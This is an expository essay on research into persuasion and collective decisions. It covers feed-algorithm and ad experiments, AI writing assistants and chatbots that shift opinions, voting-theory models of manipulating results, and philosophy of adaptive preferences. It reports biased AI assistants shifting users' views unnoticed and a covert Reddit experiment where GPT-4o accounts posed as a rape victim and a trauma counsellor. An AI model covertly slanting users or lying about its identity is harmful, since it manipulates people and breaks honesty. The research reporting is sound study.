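In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. The experiment had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, turnout, hostility between the parties or opinions of the candidates. Any effect on opinions of Trump was probably no larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

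The result for votes is less precise. Allcott and colleagues scored a vote for Trump as 1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. They could rule out an average change of more than about 0.027. (They call this 0.027 percentage points, but on their scale it is a proportion.) The result therefore doesn't rule out a change of about 2.7 points in the margin between the candidates among these users, which is more than Biden's lead in several of the states that decided the election.

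Many of the advertisements weren't meant to change anyone's mind. On Facebook, 46 per cent of the presidential advertisements that people saw asked for donations and only 26 per cent aimed to persuade. Campaigns showed most of them to their own supporters. The experiment shows that the advertising of 2020 did little, but a campaign aimed at opponents might have worked.

Other researchers in the project changed more of what people saw. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott and Gentzkow had people deactivate their accounts for six weeks. This made them less politically active, mainly online, and those who left Facebook knew less about general news. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people posts in chronological order instead of letting an algorithm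 choose them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut by about a third the posts people saw from sources that shared their politics. The last two experiments each lasted three months and substantially changed what people read, but neither had a measurable effect on political attitudes.

Critics pointed out in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to show less unreliable news, so Guess and colleagues may have compared the time-ordered feed with an unusually harmless algorithm.

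Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have changed attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that worked without the company's help. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign with 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to three years of the usual change in American attitudes, but they didn't establish that the effect would last.

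*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its time-ordered one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on which policies mattered most, on the criminal investigations of Trump and on the war in Ukraine. They did not change party or become more hostile to the other side.

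People who switched the algorithm off on X did not clearly move back. Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This helps explain why Guess and colleagues found no clear effect when they took Meta's algorithm away from people who had used it for years. An experiment that removes an influence may find a much smaller effect than the influence had when it was new.

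### Suggestions while you type

A writing assistant acts when someone is already writing about a subject, so it doesn't have to steer the conversation towards politics or compete with other posts. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others got suggested phrases from a language model set up to favour one side. The suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

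In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that users' attitudes moved towards the side favoured by an AI writing assistant's suggestions (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, 2026). The subjects included standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking. Most users did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Reading the same suggestions as a list had less effect than getting them while writing, so the information in them can't be the only reason attitudes changed.

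In the choice-blindness experiments, false answers had a stronger effect when people defended them. Accepting a suggested sentence is a little like defending a view that someone else supplied. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. Warnings had worked better against ChatGPT's arguments about economics, perhaps because people can argue with a chatbot but not with a program that finishes their sentences.

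In these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to write about it. They measured attitudes soon afterward, so we don't know how long the changes last. Most people rarely write about the death penalty, so the effect in ordinary life depends on how often they use such assistants for anything political, as it did with the slanted chatbot.

### How much a small effect matters

Simon argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a useful but limited saving.

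In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument about the American midterm elections of November 2026. When one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied continued the exchange for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would produce 170 to 340 long exchanges. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, suggesting that people seldom start such conversations themselves. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

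Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons, the Republicans might have done worse without the advertising, and the advertisements, though made with AI, were not conversations.

Attention is less of an obstacle in places where people go to argue. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Accounts run by GPT-4o changed people's minds more often than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, so part of their success may have come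 from lying. Linch nonetheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and doubts that AI is yet as persuasive in the wider world as a typical professional.

Those who worry more about small effects can reply that reach matters as much as persuasiveness. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on how much a message affects each person. If an open conversation persuades 21 people in 100 but only 1 per cent of voters agree to have one, such conversations persuade about two voters in a thousand. A hidden slant in a chatbot that half of all voters use would persuade five in a thousand if it persuaded 1 user in 100. This comparison assumes that the estimate of 1 percentage point is right, though the true figure may be zero.

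Small effects can also be worth paying for. According to a Cato Institute brief on Meta's advertising experiment, $1,000 of advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Earlier research put the figure for television at about 6. The true return in Meta's experiment may be much lower than 30, but an experiment that finds no detectable effect can't show that the money was wasted. Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

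Repetition might turn small effects into large ones. Suppose a weekly message moves people by half a point, and 80 per cent of any change survives until the following week. The total is 0.9 points after the second message and 1.22 after the third, and it approaches 0.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.5 points. If only 20 per cent survives each week, the total levels off at about 0.6 points. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers and commentators have generally accepted both that the effects of partisan media fade and that they build up with repeated exposure.

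In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, opinion change did not build up over eight weeks. People who were likely to give the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments, but their opinions moved no further. However, users had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The experiment is good evidence that a discreet chatbot gets few chances to repeat itself, but we can't learn much from it about someone who hears the same slant several times a week for years, for instance because they regularly discuss the news with a chatbot.

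All of these experiments could miss some influence. They compare people who get a message with people who don't, but both groups live in the same country, read much of the same news and talk to each other. If a platform gradually made people everywhere talk more about immigration, the control group would hear more about it too, and the experiment would underestimate the effect. The accounts that people on X kept following may be starting such a change, since followers can repeat what they read to friends who never use the site. To measure this, researchers would have to assign whole towns or regions to different versions of a platform and follow them for years, and they would need many towns to detect an effect of one or two points.

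## What happens to a collective decision when opinions can be moved?

A shift of one or two percentage points in public opinion can reverse a collective decision or leave it unchanged, depending on how close the vote is, whose opinions change and how the aggregation rule counts their preferences.

### A lead of four points

Suppose option A leads option B by 52 per cent to 48. Each A supporter who switches lowers A's total by one vote and raises B's by one, so the two sides tie once 2 per cent of the electorate have switched. If a conversation turns 21 per cent of the A supporters it reaches, as the open chatbot conversation about basic income roughly did, a persuader has to reach about 18 per cent of A's supporters, or 9.5 per cent of the electorate (2 / 0.21), to force a tie. If it turns only 1 per cent, which was the estimate for the chatbot with a hidden slant, A still wins by about 51.5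 to 48.5 even when the persuader reaches every A supporter.

This calculation assumes that everyone votes, that the persuader can find A's supporters and that the other side does nothing. It also assumes that people who change their opinion in a survey change their vote too, and that nobody changes back before polling day. If only a third of the effect lasts until polling day, the conversation changes the votes of 7 per cent of the people it reaches, and the persuader needs to reach 55 per cent of A's supporters instead of 18. If people who stop supporting A stay at home instead of voting for B, each of them changes the margin by one vote instead of two, and the persuader needs to reach 37 per cent of A's supporters.

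Still, an effect of 1 per cent can decide a very close vote. If it reached all of A's supporters, it would overturn a lead of 50.4 to 49.6.

### Means and medians

When people choose an amount instead of a side, the rule for combining the amounts determines whose change of mind affects the result most. Suppose the five members of the housing cooperative want to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand pounds on their building. The table shows how the mean and median change when a persuader alters some of these figures.

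| What the persuader does | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Moves the top member from 50 to 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Moves the middle member from 30 to 45 | 33 | 40 |
| Raises everyone's figure by 5 | 35 | 35 |

If the budget is the mean of the five members' requests, a persuader can raise it by any amount by changing one member's request. For example, getting the member with the highest request to ask for 400 would raise the budget to 100. If the budget is the median, changing one request can't raise it above 40, however large the new request is, and the persuader would have to win over three of the five members to reach 100.

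Using the median opinion protects a group's decision from a few people being persuaded to take extreme positions, but not from a small shift in everyone's opinion in the same direction. It also gives a persuader a reason to focus on people near the middle. They may be easier to move, since the choice-blindness experiments found that people with strong opinions resisted better.

### The cheapest way to change a result

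Computer scientists have a more general measure of how close a result is to changing. In 2006, Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra defined the bribery problem, which is to find the cheapest changes that make a chosen option win, given everyone's ballot, the voting rule and the price of changing each ballot. In a later version, called swap bribery, the briber pays for each swap of two neighbouring options in a voter's ranking, so a small change costs less than a complete reversal.

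In the vote about the roof, patching beats re-tiling by three votes to two. If one of those three voters swaps the two options, re-tiling wins. Replacement, which the three rank last and the other two rank second, needs four swaps to beat both other options. One of the three has to move it from last place to first, which takes two swaps, and two other members have to move it above re-tiling, which takes one swap each.

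The same calculation works for persuasion if each swap is measured in conversations instead of money. The cheapest bribe then becomes the smallest persuasion campaign that changes the result. Edith Elkind and Faliszewski made this connection in 2010, when they treated bribery as a model of campaign management. In the 52 to 48 vote, the persuader needs 2 per cent of the electorate to switch, and each switch takes about five conversations. That number would vary between people, since a committed partisan might take hundreds of conversations and someone who had never thought about the subject only two or three. Unlike a bribe in the model, a conversation may fail, so a persuader who wants to be sure of winning has to plan for more than the average.

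Under some voting rules, the cheapest bribe is hard to find, but this protects voters only weakly. Swap bribery under the Borda count, for example, is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. The difficulty arises when there are many options, and most important votes have only a few. With two options, a persuader can find the cheapest campaign by starting with the people who are cheapest to persuade and continuing until the other option's lead is gone. He also doesn't need the cheapest campaign, only one he can afford. If he just wants to move his favourite option up people's Borda ballots, a fast method finds a campaign that costs at most twice the minimum.

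*Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games* (Hoefer, Koglin and Tel, 2025) studies a campaign that chooses what information to reveal to people who then influence each other. If the campaign wants as many people as possible to end up within a chosen range of opinion, even approximating the best plan is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable when there are only a few possible facts to reveal, such as whether a product is good or bad. For several other goals, including making opinions as divided as possible, the best plan is to reveal either everything or nothing.

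### The order of the options

Someone who controls how people see the options may be able to change a collective decision without persuading anyone. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, studied this for rules based on approval ballots, on which voters tick every option they approve of. In their model, each voter has a fixed ranking and a fixed view of which options are acceptable. She sees the options one at a time and approves each one that is acceptable and better than everything she has seen so far. She can't withdraw a tick. A good option that comes first thus becomes an anchor that makes later ones look worse.

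Suppose two voters prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *b* to *a*, and all five find both acceptable. If each voter sees her favourite first, she approves only that one, and *b* wins by three to two. If everyone sees *a* first, all five approve *a*, and only the three who prefer *b* then approve *b* too, so *a* wins by five to three, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou proved that an approval-based rule always gives the same result, regardless of the order in which voters see the options, only if it is constant, meaning that it ignores the ballots and always gives the same answer. If a rule depends on the ballots at all, there must be a situation in which changing one voter's ballot changes the result. A planner can get different ballots from that voter by changing the order in which she sees the options, so a single voter with this bias is enough for the planner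 to change the result.

But this only shows that every useful rule fails in some situation. Under approval voting, no reordering can change the winner when more people rank one option first than find any other option acceptable. In the example, three people rank *b* first but five find *a* acceptable, so the order matters. A planner also needs some information about the voters. Without any, she can't choose an order under approval voting that is sure to do at least as well for her as every other order. Knowing how many voters rank each option first, or how many find it acceptable, can be enough, and she could get those numbers from an ordinary opinion poll.

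Real voters are less sensitive to order than those in the model. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied elections in California, where a lottery determines the order of names on the ballot. In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. In general elections, where most voters can follow a party, being listed first made no clear difference for major-party candidates. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite similar evidence from Californian ballot initiatives, where framing affected support for obscure proposals but had much less effect when there was a vigorous campaign.

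### Elites who choose what the public wants

Order effects don't change people's preferences. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) instead models what public opinion a ruling elite would create if it could pay to change it. The elite chooses between two policies, and the one it wants varies unpredictably from one period to the next. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. It can raise or lower that support, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinion then stays the same until someone pays to change it again.

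Kunievsky proves that such an elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and it moves opinion faster as persuasion gets cheaper. An elite that doesn't know what it will want next year benefits from a public it can easily tip either way. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the change, for example, moving support from 80 per cent to 50 costs 36 times as much as moving it from 55 per cent to 50.

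But when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, the rival can easily tip an even split too, so the elite in power may prefer to build a majority too large to be worth overturning. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the rival, and persuading a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². The rival will then pay to move at most 20 per cent of the public, so a majority of more than 70 to 30 is safe. If persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival will pay to move up to 40 per cent, and only a majority of more than 90 to 10 is safe. If the cost falls below 4*x*², no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, lopsided majorities can last when persuasion is expensive, but when it is very cheap, both elites return to an even split.

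The model assumes that persuasion always works if the elite pays enough, and that people stay persuaded. Most of the effect of a chatbot conversation fades within months, so a real elite would have to keep paying. In the model, "polarization" means only an even split, not hostility or extreme views. The result for a single elite is still worrying given the earlier arithmetic, because an effect of 1 per cent can decide a vote when the public is evenly split.

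### Rankings that never settle

*Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) models people who influence each other's rankings directly, unlike the public in Kunievsky's model, whose members don't talk to each other. Each person listens to particular people, perhaps to some more than others. In every round, she works out how a Borda count among those people would rank the options, and moves her own ranking one small step towards the result. Some people may be stubborn and never change their rankings.

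If everyone agrees and nobody is stubborn, they continue to agree. Otherwise the group must eventually either settle or cycle through the same combinations of rankings, because the number of possible combinations is finite. Boudourides proves that some groups cycle forever. This can happen when people copy each other in a ring, or when two stubborn camps with opposite rankings influence everyone else.

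Suppose the cooperative is choosing only between patching and re-tiling, and the three members who favour patching listen only to the two who favour re-tiling, and vice versa. Boudourides also studies a version in which people adopt the local ranking at once instead of in small steps. In that version, the three switch to re-tiling while the two switch to patching, so the majority now favours re-tiling. They all switch back in the next round, so the result depends on when the vote is held.

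This depends on everyone changing their minds at the same moment, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. If the five revised their views one at a time in a random order, they would end up agreeing, though the order would affect what they agreed on. If they all moved in small steps, they would end up indifferent. In a ring where each person copies the one before, the rankings travel round the ring, so everybody keeps changing their mind but the total vote for each option never changes.

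### When voters share a source

Groups also vote on questions of fact, such as whether a patch will hold for ten years. Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to trust a majority on such questions, but Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, notes that real voters often don't meet its conditions.

In the earlier example, 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if they judge independently. If they judge independently on only half of all questions, and on the other half they all follow one source that is also right 60 per cent of the time, each voter is as accurate as before. But the majority is then right only about 79 per cent of the time, halfway between 98 and 60.

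A minority of followers can do even more damage if they always follow the source. In this table, everyone else judges independently, and both the source and the independent voters are right 60 per cent of the time:

| Followers among the 101 voters | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 60% |

If a source with 20 followers is wrong, all 20 vote the wrong way. At least 51 of the other 81 voters then have to be right to outvote them, which happens only about a third of the time. With 50 followers, the source effectively decides the outcome of every vote.

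A persuader who misleads people can do more harm than a fallible source. If false arguments reduced each voter's accuracy from 60 to 45 per cent, a majority of 101 independent voters would be right only 16 per cent of the time. Majority voting in a large group amplifies the voters' common tendency, whether that is to be right or wrong.

### Does talking make a group less accurate?

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people see each other's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, seated in separate cubicles. They answered each question five times and earned money for good estimates. Between attempts, they saw the group's average or everyone's answers on some questions, and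 no information about the others' answers on the rest.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The students still became more confident than those who hadn't seen other people's answers. The true answer was also more often near the edge of the group's range, or outside it.

A group's guesses can become more misleading without their average getting worse. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160, which gives an average of 110. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise them to 105, 110 and 115. The average is still 110, but someone who relied on the range of guesses would now rule out the correct answer.

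These three people have nonetheless become more accurate on average. If we measure errors by their squares, the average individual error always equals the error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates:

- before: 1,500 = 100 + 1,400
- after: 117 = 100 + 17 (rounded)

So if the estimates converge and the group's average doesn't change, the typical individual error must have fallen. Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that this applies to the Zurich experiment too, and that a reanalysis of its data confirmed it. The students' higher confidence was therefore partly justified, although the group's average estimate was no more accurate than before.

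The Zurich data also show how much the choice between mean and median can matter. The true number of murders was 198. The median of the students' first estimates was 170, but a few very high guesses pulled the mean up to 838. Lorenz and colleagues also removed four estimates that they took for jokes. Some students had apparently entered enormous numbers just to see how far the group's average would move.

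Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion about social influence. They randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network or to a control group that saw nobody else's answers. In a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's estimates became more accurate as people revised them. In a centralised network, where a few people had far more influence than the rest, the group's error was as likely to grow as to shrink, depending on whether those few were right.

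Becker offers two explanations for the improvement. One is that people with good estimates tend to revise them less, so they pull the others towards the truth. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 130. If the person who is right doesn't move, the average falls to 122.5. The other is that when people guess a quantity, often most of the guesses are too low and a few are very high. As people converge towards the mean, the median rises and gets closer to the truth. Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such improvements.

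Neither result seems to be a general law. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four sets of experimental data with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of a network also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already made a similar argument with a mathematical model, in which influence helps or harms a group depending on how diverse and accurate it is at the start. On the murder question, for example, the students would have got closer to 198 if they had moved slightly from their median of 170 towards their mean of 838, but much further from it if they had moved most of the way.

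None of these experiments included anyone trying to mislead the group. Participants in Zurich had no reason to misreport their estimates, since they were paid for accuracy. In a real dispute, a persuader could look for the central person in a centralised network, because changing that person's mind might change everyone else's. Decentralised networks have no such person, but people in them can still pass on a false claim that several of them heard from the same source.

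### Is there a will of the people?

The American political scientist William Riker argued that an election result, unlike a group's estimate, cannot be compared with a true answer. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he maintained that talk of "the will of the people" is meaningless because the result depends too much on how someone arranged the vote.

Part of his argument is that reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same ballots, as they did for the cooperative's roof. Another part concerns circular majorities. In Arrow's example, majorities prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament. If a committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the agenda can get any result:

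- To get disarmament, start with cold war against hot war. Cold war wins, then loses to disarmament.
- To get cold war, start with hot war against disarmament. Hot war wins, then loses to cold war.
- To get hot war, start with disarmament against cold war. Disarmament wins, then loses to hot war.

Riker added that we only see votes, never the preferences behind them, so we can't tell which results reflect what people wanted and which come from a clever agenda or strategic misreporting. A skilled politician can also break up a majority by introducing a new issue, which is how Riker interpreted the rise of slavery as an issue before the American Civil War. He thought elections were still worth having because they let voters remove bad rulers, but not because they reveal what the public wants.

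Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that all this is possible but seldom happens. If every ranking were equally common, a large electorate choosing among three options would have a circular majority about 9 per cent of the time. Real preferences are much less random, partly because people who care about the same things tend to rank options similarly. Circular majorities should therefore be rarer, and reasonable voting rules should usually pick the same winner. Agenda-setters also face opponents who can propose amendments or bring a question back later.

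Mackie also re-examined the historical cases that Riker and others had offered as evidence, and concluded that nearly all were mistaken. In 1956, for instance, the US House of Representatives voted to add a ban on segregation to a school funding bill, then rejected the amended bill. Riker thought the House would have passed the original bill, which would make the majorities circular. But he had to infer this from what he believed members' preferences were, and Mackie disputes the inference. Riker also can't easily say both that true preferences are unknowable and that he has found circular majorities among them.

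Mackie is more convincing than Riker about agendas, at least for large elections with a few familiar options. But they were mainly arguing about whether votes faithfully represent the preferences people already have. When A leads B by 52 to 48, there is no circular majority and no agenda to control, and every reasonable rule picks A. A persuader can still make B the winner by changing the minds of just over 2 per cent of the electorate. Most voters would then want B on the day, but whether B is the will of the people would depend on how the persuader changed those voters' minds.

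## Which preferences should count if all of them have been shaped?

Parents, friends and advertisers have already shaped people's preferences before a persuader reverses a majority, so the earlier preferences are not the real ones merely because they came first. A rule that excluded every preference with an outside cause would leave none to count. An objection to counting a preference therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that somebody influenced it.

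Marta, a hypothetical fifteen-year-old, has parents who left school at fourteen and raised her to think that more schooling is wasted on people like them. Until last week she wanted to leave school and work on the family farm. Then a teacher from the next town talked to her for an hour about what she could study and what people with a diploma earn, and she now wants to stay until she is eighteen. The town council is asking its young people whether to pay for an upper school. The other young people are evenly split, so the result depends on which of Marta's two preferences the council counts.

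### Taking people at their word

The simplest answer is to count whatever Marta says on the day of the survey. This is appealing because nobody can overrule her for her own good. The economist John Harsanyi, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), starts from a principle he calls preference autonomy, which holds that only a person's own wants can be the final test of what is good for that person. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a practical reason for friends to be cautious about overruling each other, which is that people are bad at working out what someone else would want on reflection and too fond of running other people's lives. If his imaginary friend Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky would let Fred's decision stand.

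Discounting people's preferences because others have shaped them has an ugly history. French women did not vote until 1945, partly because republican politicians had feared for decades that women would vote as their priests told them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster makes two objections to judging policies by how well they satisfy people's desires. First, if desires adjust completely to circumstances, every policy satisfies them. The town's young people may learn to want an upper school if the council builds one, and not to want one if it doesn't. They would be content either way, so the council can't use their contentment to decide whether to build it. Second, satisfying desires that people have scaled back to fit their circumstances doesn't seem good enough.

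The council could avoid the first problem by counting preferences on a fixed date before it decides, but a persuader could still influence the count by visiting people the day before.

These objections are much stronger against a planner than against an election. A planner who judges people's welfare by their satisfaction assumes that satisfaction tracks their interests. The case for equal votes doesn't need that assumption. It can rest on the danger of letting anyone decide whose vote deserves more weight, and that danger remains even if many voters are mistaken about what is good for them.

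### The fox and the grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, and Elster calls this an adaptive preference. A utilitarian, who judges policies by how far they satisfy people's wants, would still see no loss in keeping the grapes from him.

People unconsciously relieve the pain of wanting what they can't have by coming to think less of it. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get is doing something different, and so is someone who tastes the grapes and finds them sour. In his chapter for Sen and Williams, Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the change reverses. A fox who had adapted would want the grapes again once he could reach them, whereas someone who has learned about an option keeps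 the new preference when the old circumstances return. This is only a rough test, because addictions can be irreversible too.

Elster also tentatively proposes a condition that autonomous preferences should meet. If a person prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is available, she should not prefer *y* to *x* when another set is. A change in the options may still turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference.

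The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about a broader kind of adaptation. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's fox first wants something and then gives up on it, whereas people who grow up deprived may never have wanted more. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen describes a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers complained about their health but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. These were beliefs about health rather than preferences, but a government that allocated doctors according to complaints would have favoured the widowers.

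In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum gives an example closer to Marta's. Malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh had not thought of their water supply as bad until they learned from a government programme that it was. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a visiting nurse. They were less satisfied than before, but it would be odd to say the programme had harmed them.

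Elster found the same pattern in a study of American soldiers, who were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. The usual explanation is that better chances created excessive hopes. Elster also suggests that soldiers with little chance of promotion had stopped wanting it. On either explanation, a general who judged by satisfaction alone would conclude that he should promote fewer people.

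It is often sensible to adapt preferences to the options available. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has done this, and nobody should discount her love of swimming. One might count only the adaptive preferences that people approve of on reflection, but this test might not exclude the preference of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, since he might approve of it too.

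Discounting adaptive preferences is also troubling because the council would listen least to the people with the fewest options. Elster points out that a small set of options is more likely to produce such preferences. Sen and Nussbaum avoid this problem by having the council measure people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be, and provide options whether or not people ask for them. Adults could then choose whether to use those options, although Nussbaum would require children to go to school.

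Marta's old preference looks adaptive, since she had no upper school to attend. Her parents may have been the ones who dismissed schooling because it was out of reach, and then taught her that it was worthless. To apply Elster's test, the council would have to refuse to open the school and see whether she went back to saying she had never wanted one. That is a bad way to find out, and the council would learn more by opening the school. If Marta could stay in school and still chose the farm, the lack of a school couldn't be the reason.

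### What would Marta want if she knew more?

Harsanyi counts a person's true preferences rather than her manifest ones. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his request without helping him.

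This correction doesn't change people's aims. If Marta always wanted a good income and didn't know what a diploma was worth, her new preference is the better guide to her aims, but if the teacher invented the figures, her old one is. Unlike counting preferences as they stand, this view can explain why it matters whether a persuader tells the truth.

Full information is harder to define when the choice is between two ways of life. Elster considers letting people try each alternative before they choose, for instance by raising them in the city and the countryside in alternate years. He thinks this would leave them with "more information, but also with less character". Even a shorter trial changes the person who has to judge it. Marta might find the farm dull after three years at school, or the school pointless after three years on the farm. Both future Martas would know something she doesn't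 know at fifteen, but they would disagree about which life is better.

Information also doesn't remove every preference people would like to exclude. Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986, online 2010), notes that a theory based only on how well wants are satisfied can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. By "laundering", Goodin means cleaning up preferences before counting them, instead of counting them all and then overruling the bad results. Harsanyi similarly excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, because he thinks utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

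Some laundering would affect Marta's family. Her father may want her to leave school more strongly than she wants to stay. Sen and Williams discuss a man who would rather not read a book, but wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. They argue that his stronger desire need not count for more, because what she reads is her business. On this view, the council should give little weight to the father's preference, however strong or well informed it is.

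But sadists can be well informed, so excluding their preferences requires a moral judgment that information alone can't supply. Harsanyi concedes this in a footnote, saying that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward but leaving it for another time. The list of candidates for laundering can also grow to include many people's strongest convictions. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) discusses not only antisocial preferences but also political, moral and altruistic ones, and personal preferences that depend on preferences about other people.

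### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim for humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, since its programmers might be wrong about morality. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed.

Three terms describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Marta could easily understand what she would want after seeing accurate wage figures, but what she would want after twenty years of philosophy might make no sense to her now. Spread is unpredictability, as when her choice would depend on which teacher she happened to meet. Muddle is inconsistency, as when she would regret staying and would also regret leaving.

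The best argument for the proposal is that people's moral views have improved. An AI built in 1800 to satisfy the preferences of the time might have preserved slavery, and people today presumably have blind spots too. Extrapolation might correct the programmers' mistakes, which a fixed list of principles would preserve.

Yudkowsky also suggested, as a safeguard, that distant or uncertain wishes should count for more as warnings than as instructions. If our remote future selves would probably place an enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should avoid destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't make everyone eat them. Another safeguard was that the AI should stop and ask when people's wishes are too chaotic to predict. To aggregate wishes, he proposed weighing their strength and clarity as well as their number, so that a strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity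 might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, though he had doubts about this rule by the time he finished the essay.

A common complaint is that learning changes what people want as well as helping them get it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed by an abstract puzzle. A hunter-gatherer who learned enough to care about the puzzle might no longer care about becoming chief. It isn't obvious that his new wishes are what he really wanted all along.

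### The order of the arguments

Reflection may also lead to different conclusions depending on which argument a person hears first. Suppose Marta starts undecided, at 50 on a scale from 0 (leave now) to 100 (stay until eighteen). She hears from the teacher and from her grandmother, who argues for the farm. Both are honest. Each argument moves her 20 points toward the speaker's side, or only 5 if she already leans the other way.

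| Who speaks first | After the first speaker | After both | After hearing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| Grandmother | 30 | 35 | 20 |

Marta hears the same arguments in both cases and ends up on opposite sides. More reflection makes the gap wider.

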